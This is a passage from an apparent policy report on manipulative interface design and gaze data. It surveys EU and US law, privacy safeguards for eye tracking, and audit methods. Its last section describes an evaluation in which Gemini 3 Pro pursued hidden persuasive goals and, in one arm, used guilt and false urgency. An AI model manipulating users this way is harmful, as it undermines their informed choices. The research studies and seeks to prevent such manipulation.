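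One argument for the list is that companies need to know in advance whom they must treat with special care. Cohen concedes that a fully subjective test could be unfair, since a company might become liable for a lapse of attention it had nothing to do with. This argument is much weaker when the company's own model has found the lapse. A law could hold companies responsible only for personal weaknesses that their systems had detected or used, which would protect Ana without requiring every shop to anticipate her habits.

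### European rules on deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies even without significant harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because the blue "verified" tick misled users about whether X had checked who was behind an account.

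The rule is narrow, though. It covers only platforms, which publish other people's material, so it doesn't apply to a coffee shop that sells its own coffee. It also exempts small platforms, and it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. Those laws cover much of what happens between shops and their customers.

The 2005 directive is therefore the main protection for Ana. It prohibits traders from hiding important information or presenting it unclearly if this is likely to lead people to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. But it usually judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, or on the average member of the group the trader is addressing. The shop could truthfully reply that the average customer would have seen the price, even though this is why it used that placement only for Ana. A court might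 treat Ana as a group of one because the page was made for her, but the directive was not written with such pages in mind.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says one reason is that the directive predates the attention economy and personalisation. Article 10 of the proposal would ban any online interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, closing the gap left by the Digital Services Act. A regulator would not have to prove significant harm or show that Ana lost money. In the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

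The proposal also includes a blacklist of designs that would always be illegal. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) reported ten of them shortly before the proposal was published, and *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives pre-ticked extras, nagging pop-ups and false claims of low stock as examples. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. A free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted, which might help Ana if a court treated her £5 first month as a trial.

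It is less clear how far the proposal would protect people with unusual weaknesses. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. This seems to answer Cohen, but the wording quoted by EU Internet Law & Policy Blog refers to a "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which would describe a bereavement far better than a habit of not looking at the lower left of a screen.

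The rules on profiling have a similar gap. The proposal would ban adverts targeted by profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health data. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports not finding it in the relevant article. The watch shop would have to consider the general ban on manipulative interfaces, but probably not the profiling rule.

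Adults would also be able to switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the proposed KIDS Act would together make "addictive design" a term in the operative provisions of EU law for the first time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. Instagram's optional break reminders showed that an off switch helps only the users who find it.

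None of this was law at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text, and the proposed rules would apply only 12 months after that text entered into force.

### Gaze under European data protection law

Data protection law might stop the watch shop without anyone having to define manipulation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a gaze record linked to Tom's account is personal data. The shop needs a legal basis for using it, such as his consent, and must tell him the purpose. Tom agreed to eye tracking so that he could select things. If that was the only purpose the shop gave him, using the same data to time discounts is probably unlawful, even if the discounts made him happy.

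Gaze data gets the GDPR's stronger protection for biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. The shop already knows who Tom is from his login, so this protection would not normally apply. Health data also has stronger protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals sensitive information, in a case about publishing a spouse's name, which could reveal someone's sexual orientation. A gaze record that a shop used to infer autism would presumably count as sensitive too.

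The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, to include data that doesn't identify anyone. It also requires companies to tell people when they use a system that infers emotions or intentions from such data. If the shop's software infers from Tom's eyes that he is about to buy, the shop may have to tell him it uses such a system.

Cohen doubts that notices and consent can protect people much. People see thousands of privacy notices and can't predict how a company will later reuse what it collects. Someone who refuses to share data may still be predictable from the data of similar people who agreed. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, including ones based on profiling. Cohen notes that European regulators have said targeted advertising could count as such a decision if it uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities,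 but a company can get around the right by obtaining explicit consent. Tom does have a simple right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and the shop would then have to stop, but he would first have to know about it.

### Consumer law in the United States

The United States has no federal law specifically about manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

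These tests treat small losses differently from the AI Act's ban. Under FTC policy, a small injury to many people can be substantial, so the FTC could add up the losses of many coffee subscribers. The FTC also judges a message aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group, which would help its case if the shop argued that most people would have noticed the price.

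Tom's case would be weaker. He could have avoided any loss by ignoring the discount, and the FTC would struggle to show that he suffered an injury. The FTC's best argument would probably be about privacy. If the shop said it used eye tracking only to select items, that statement was false, and the FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception.

For subscriptions, the FTC has a more specific law. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires sellers to disclose all important terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC sued Amazon under this law, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime service without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.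 The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, and it required Amazon to add a clear button for declining Prime.

In the Amazon case, the FTC had to show what the pages disclosed, whether customers had consented and how they could cancel. It did not need a theory of attention. If Ana lived in the United States, she could rely on the same law, because a renewal price is an important term and a seller has hardly disclosed it clearly if the seller puts it where they expect a customer not to look. The regulator would still need to see the version of the page that Ana was shown.

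The law covers only charges that continue until the customer cancels, so it wouldn't apply to Tom's watch. The FTC also tried to issue a broader rule to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step.

### Neural data and the inferences that escape it

At least four American states have passed laws that protect neural data. Their definitions differ, and none clearly covers an ordinary gaze record:

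| State | In force since | What counts as neural data | Does it cover gaze? | Does it cover a brain response predicted from a video? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, protected if used to identify someone | Only if used for identification, and perhaps as another kind of biological data | Probably not |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of either system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Probably not | No |
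| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | No | Probably not |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | No | No |

A camera that tracks Tom's eyes measures a movement his nervous system produces, not the nervous system itself. Montana's law makes this distinction explicit by excluding pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate from its definition of neural data. The chatbot in the persuasion trial tried to infer what people felt by reading their pupils and heart rates, but its pupil readings would not count as neural data under that law.

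Predicted brain responses fit these definitions even less well. An advertiser that runs TRIBE v2 on an advert measures no viewer, so it collects no individual's neural data. If a company adapted such a model to Tom using scans of his brain, the laws would generally cover the scans, though Colorado's might cover them only if the company used them to identify him. It is less clear whether the laws would cover the adapted model's later predictions.

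Other state laws fill some of these gaps. California's general privacy law treats inferences about someone's preferences, behaviour or psychological tendencies as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Tom could ask to see or delete such a profile, although most of it would not get the extra protection for sensitive data. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, so it would probably apply to a list of shoppers whom an algorithm had classed as autistic from their gaze. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect biometric identifiers without consent, but its law covers scans of the iris and retina, not records of where someone looks.

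The MIND Act, a US Senate bill that three Democrats announced in September 2025, comes closer to addressing the worry about attention. It would direct the FTC to study neural data and related data that can reveal a mental state, and it mentions eye tracking. But it mainly calls for a report and recommendations, so passing it would not immediately restrict the watch shop. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. The DETOUR Act, which senators introduced several times starting in 2019, would have banned large platforms from using interfaces that impair users' autonomy, but Congress never passed it.

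UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and also other data, such as eye movements, from which someone could infer a mental state. The coverage of this other data matters most here, and it makes the recommendation broader than the American state laws. It also recommends that governments guard against manipulative commercial uses, including marketing to people while they sleep. The recommendation isn't binding, so countries have to write its principles into their own laws before anyone can enforce them against a company.

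### The case against broader rules

The simplest objection to banning manipulation is that nobody has defined it well enough. Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would fine companies for interfaces "likely to" manipulate. A designer who makes the "subscribe" button larger than the "no thanks" link can't be sure whether that is emphasis or manipulation. A blacklist gives more certainty, but its ten designs are ones regulators already know, and a layout that exploits one customer's habits might not match any of them.

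Stricter rules on gaze could also ban useful applications. Some people with disabilities, for example, control their computers by gaze. A shop could also use Tom's gaze to move an important warning to where he will see it. A ban on personalising pages by gaze would prevent this. Banning it only when it goes against the customer's interests would raise the problem of definition again.

Businesses complain about the burden. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three European retail associations argue that existing law is largely adequate against dark patterns and that the proposal would add costs for retailers who already comply. They want better enforcement first, particularly against sellers outside the EU. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), the technology industry association CCIA complains that the proposal duplicates existing rules. EU Internet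 Law & Policy Blog, which has no obvious stake, also describes 12 months as short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

The retailers have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they are right about enforcement. European law has banned false claims that an offer is about to end since 2005, and a second ban on the same trick will achieve little if nobody checks the timers. The Commission, however, estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. That figure includes the value of people's lost time, which is hard to price, and the Commission wants the law to pass. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the proposal on behalf of European consumer groups because it would set clearer limits.

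In the United States, broader rules must also comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That protection doesn't cover misleading advertising, so a rule against Ana's page should be safe. Tom's discount is harder to restrict because it is truthful. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. The court held that the law unfairly singled out marketers and their message, since other people could still use the same records. A law that let shops use gaze data for anything except selling might fail for the same reason, but one that restricted the collection of gaze data for all purposes would have a better chance of being upheld.

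In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform exercises free speech when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a personalised feed whose algorithm responds only to how users behave. The watch shop's software is closer to the second case, since it expresses no view about watches and acts when Tom looks back a third time.

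## Technical and design safeguards

If Tom's headset had sent the watch shop only his selections, the shop could not have timed its discount to his gaze. Limiting the data that apps receive is the most direct safeguard, but researchers have mostly tested whether it hides people's identities, not whether it prevents manipulation. Labels and warnings have had weak or mixed effects in trials. Limits on what companies may optimise might do more, but there is very little evidence about them.

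### What a ban on eye tracking would lose

The bluntest safeguard would be to ban eye tracking, but people with disabilities would then lose gaze-controlled computers. A ban would also end other valuable uses, such as car cameras that warn drivers when they look away from the road and reading software that offers to explain a word when a child keeps going back to it.

Some helpful uses steer attention without the person noticing. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2021) describes a technique that flickers part of an image at the edge of someone's vision. The flicker draws the person's eyes, and an eye tracker switches it off before they reach it. This kind of guidance has helped novices learn to find abnormalities in mammograms. A shop could use the same flicker to draw a customer's eyes away from a price.

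Most of these uses need little data. A car only has to detect that the driver has looked away for too long, and it can then discard the measurement. Reading software might store the words a child found hard, but it can work without sending them to a retailer. A rule that kept gaze data on the device and barred its use in sales would therefore preserve most of the benefits.

### Limiting what apps receive

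David-John and colleagues proposed a "gatekeeper", software on the headset that withholds raw gaze data from apps and gives them only certain measurements, such as how long the wearer looked at a rectangle the app specifies. The researchers designed these measurements partly for advertisers. The gatekeeper makes it harder to recognise people by their eye movements, but the coffee shop could still draw a rectangle around the renewal price and learn that Ana never looked at it.

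A stricter safeguard is to tell apps only what the wearer selects, as Apple says it does. Headset makers would have to enforce this, and apps would lose features that respond to a glance, such as a game character who looks back at the player. Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) found in *EyeSpy* that gaze data can still leak to apps indirectly when a headset withholds it. They also built detectors that reliably flagged attempts to get gaze data this way in their tests. Headset makers could use such detectors to screen apps, although attackers might learn to avoid them.

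Eye cameras without a lens don't form an ordinary picture, but *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) found that their data could still reveal who the wearer was. With ordinary eye cameras, software can disguise the pattern of the iris. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (Wang, Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) found that redrawing the iris in a different style hid people's identities and kept gaze estimates more accurate than the other effective methods did, but needed more computing power.

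### Adding noise to gaze data

Suppose a company publishes a seemingly anonymous map of where 500 customers looked on a page. Someone who had the data for 499 of them could subtract it from the map and recover the remaining customer's data. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (Liu, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) showed that such maps do not guarantee privacy unless the company adds noise.

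Differential privacy is a way of deciding how much noise to add. It requires any published result to be almost as likely with Ana's data as without it:

chance of a result with Ana's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without Ana's data

The same limit applies to how much more likely a result can become if Ana's data is left out. The company chooses ε, and a smaller value requires more noise. If ε is 0.1, including Ana can make a result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals very little about her. If ε is 3, including her can make a result up to about 20 times as likely, which is much weaker protection.

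In *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, Steil and Huang (2018) tested this approach on data from 20 people. The noise prevented software from identifying the participants or their gender, but the software could still detect what type of document they were reading. *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations* points out that earlier methods ignored the connection between one eye movement and the next. If Ana's gaze rests on one spot for ten measurements, each with its own random noise, averaging them removes about two-thirds of the noise.

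Live gaze data is harder to protect because delays can make people in headsets feel sick. *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* (Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested faster methods that offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The study recorded the gaze of 26 people who made virtual sandwiches for 90 seconds at a time. Software that compared one recording with another identified the right person 67.3% of the time, against about 4% for guessing. Adding noise, rounding gaze to a coarser grid or smoothing it over time reduced identification, to as little as 14.1%. Lowering the sampling rate didn't work, probably because the remaining measurements were still accurate.

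Wilson and colleagues then asked 18 people to play a game in which they destroyed approaching targets. When players had to hold their gaze on a target for half a second, strong noise or a coarse grid made the game significantly harder. When they could look at a target and pinch their fingers, they still destroyed most of the targets. Smoothing seemed to work about as well as the coarse grid, but only eight people tried it. Protecting privacy therefore interfered fairly little with play when players had a second way to confirm a choice, though someone with a hand disability might not have one.

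Noise can fail if someone learns how the headset adds it and partly reverses the process. More basically, Ana's shop doesn't need her gaze to identify her, because she has logged in. Over many recorded visits, random errors would tend to cancel out, and her habit of skipping small print might still be visible. The studies by Steil and Huang and by Wilson and colleagues did not test for this. Researchers could train a personalised gaze model on noisy data and measure how much of the gain from personalisation remained.

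### Limiting what companies optimise

Three rules could restrict what a company does with the attention data it holds:

| Rule | Who must act | Cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank posts by what people say they value | Social media platforms | Surveys, and probably less time spent on the app | Few people answer, or they give answers that sound respectable |
| Keep attention data out of pricing and consent screens | Shops and app stores | The shop can't use gaze to make a price easier to see | Software infers the same habits from clicks |
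| Separate the attention model from the sales system | Company managers and engineers | Duplicate work and slower development | A label such as "customer type 7" carries the information across |

The first rule has some evidence behind it, since the timeline that Milli and colleagues built from users' own ratings was less angry. Platforms can also combine people's answers with watch time. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos and uses the answers to predict what others will value. A simple version would be

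score = predicted seconds of watching × chance that the viewer will call the video worthwhile

A platform could score each video by multiplying the number of seconds a viewer is likely to watch by the chance that they will rate it well. A 60-second watch with a 30% chance of a good rating would score 18, while a 40-second watch with an 80% chance would score 32 and appear first. The platform should ask some viewers for their ratings the next day, because they may answer differently than they would while scrolling late at night.

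The second rule would probably matter most for rare decisions. A video feed gets hundreds of reactions a day from one person, so its operator can learn that person's weaknesses without gaze data. Ana decides whether to subscribe to coffee perhaps once a year. Her shop can't test 50 layouts on her, so without gaze data it would have to rely on clicks from other pages or on what works for similar customers.

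Banks already use something like the third rule when they separate staff who know about a planned takeover from those who trade shares. There appears to be no published trial of the second or third rule in online shops. A shop could test the second by withholding gaze data from its sales software for a random half of its customers, then comparing sales and later complaints between the two groups.

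### Protecting the choice itself

A standard layout for important choices would stop the shop from using what it knows about Ana. For instance, a regulator could require the renewal price to appear next to the "subscribe" button, in the same size as the first month's price. No layout is completely neutral, but a standard one would be the same for everybody, and anyone could check it from a screenshot. Phone makers already do something similar for app store subscriptions, where the phone's own software shows the price before the customer confirms. The shop would lose some sales. The standard layout could also fail if the shop misled customers on the previous page, or if customers got so used to the layout that they stopped reading it.

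Cooling-off periods would help Tom more than Ana. He knows what he paid for the watch and can change his mind within 14 days. Ana's first £25 charge comes a month after she signs up, so a 14-day period that starts when she subscribes would end before she discovered the price. A reminder a few days before the charge would help her more. Reminders would cost the shop little to send, though it would lose customers who now pay only because the charge surprises them. Some people would ignore the message. People can also slow themselves down with voluntary limits, like those Allcott and colleagues tested.

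### Labels and warnings

Disclosure is inexpensive and leaves people free to choose, which helps explain its appeal to lawmakers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Of those told that it was AI, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label made no significant difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

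This result doesn't mean that people failed to think, because the messages used evidence and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Other trials have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which.

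A warning about personalisation is closer to what Ana's shop might display. For Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, participants rated political adverts, some of which matched their openness to new experiences. A pop-up told them that some of the matching adverts seemed to be written to appeal to them. The table shows the average persuasiveness ratings on a five-point scale:

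| Study | Participants | Not matched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

In trials by Carrella and colleagues, matched adverts kept most of their advantage despite pop-up warnings. The researchers conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect, but their test treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, when matching itself added only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could therefore have removed more than half of the advantage and still counted as having no practical effect. The trials show that the pop-up didn't eliminate the advantage, but they don't rule out a useful reduction. They also measured how persuasive people found the adverts, not whether anyone changed their mind.

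Training may help people recognise tailored adverts. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* tested this, and Carrella and colleagues report that teaching participants about their own personalities helped them detect such adverts. The study didn't measure whether people who recognised a tailored advert were less persuaded by it.

Warnings do more when they say that something specific is false. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake, a video that AI had altered. In the second of three experiments, with 34 to 48 people in each group, the researchers counted those who thought the official was guilty because of the video:

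| Video | Warning | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | This video is a deepfake | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 89.7% |
| Real | This video is a deepfake (untrue) | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out by noise | None | 10.4% |

The specific warning had a large effect, but nearly half of the people who received it still relied on the video. About half of those who believed the video was fake also relied on it across the three experiments. Some may have been answering as they would about a character in a film, who can be guilty even though the film is fiction. The untrue warning also made people doubt a real video, so careless labels can do harm. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that adding an attack on the speaker's credibility did not make warnings more effective.

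Telling Ana "you will pay £25 a month from 1 July" is therefore likely to help her more than telling her "we have personalised this page". None of these trials tested a warning about a page fitted to someone's gaze.

### Comparing what different people see

A regulator could create 100 simulated customers who skip small print and 100 who read it, then compare the pages a shop shows each group. Comparing only two accounts could mislead, because a shop that tests layouts at random could also show them different pages. With 100 accounts in each group, random testing should give both groups a similar mix of layouts. If the price appeared at the lower left for 40 accounts in the first group and five in the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

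Headset makers would have to provide a test mode that lets auditors supply artificial gaze data. Building realistic histories for the test accounts would take time, and a shop might recognise the accounts and behave well. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their pollution when they detected an emissions test.

Donated data avoids that problem because it comes from real customers. Volunteers could install software that saves the pages they see, and researchers could compare the pages shown to people with different habits. The researchers would have to pay for secure storage, since the pages might reveal health problems or debts. Volunteers may also be more careful than most customers, and few might have the habit that a shop exploits.

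Logs would give regulators the most direct evidence. For each important page, a shop could record which version the customer saw, what kinds of data the software used and what it was designed to increase. Tom's log might show that a third look at the watch triggered the discount. Storing this would be cheap, but the log would be sensitive, so it should record the rule the software applied rather than Tom's full gaze history. Logs can be incomplete or false, and a neural network may not have a rule that anyone can read.

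A log becomes more useful if the shop also shows a standard page to a small random group of customers. Suppose 30% of customers with fitted pages cancel in the week after their first £25 charge, compared with 10% of those with the standard page. A regulator would then have good reason to think the fitted pages were hiding the price, even without knowing how the software chose them.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

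AI developers can test a model before releasing it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind, in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. A control group read one-sided information cards. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier of two funds. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false urgency, and gave the other version only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

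In the policy conversations, the first version used these tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both were better than the cards at changing people's opinions and getting them to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In some of the finance and health tests, however, the manipulative instructions made the model more influential. The results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

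A developer can't judge how much a model influences people by counting its manipulative replies, or assume that test results from one country apply elsewhere. The counts still matter if manipulation is wrong even when it fails. Measuring influence doesn't isolate manipulation either, since someone may change their mind because they heard a good argument. Large trials with real people are also slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Simulated users are cheaper, but the models tested used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people.

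Developers can also try to reduce manipulation directly. El-Sayed and colleagues describe classifiers, which are models trained to recognise tactics such as fearmongering. Developers could use them to filter manipulative replies or penalise them during training. Human raters can also teach a model which replies to avoid, but they may miss subtle manipulation or even reward it, because people like flattery. Developers could avoid relying on raters by looking for signs of manipulation inside the model, but the internal workings of large models are still hard to interpret.

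Google DeepMind's experiments covered conversation, not page design. To test a model for the trick that Ana's shop used, a developer could ask it to build a subscription page that maximises sales. In half the trials, the developer would also give the model a record of where the customer looks. If the model put the renewal price in places the customer overlooks, and did so only in those trials, the developer would know that it was using gaze data to hide the price.
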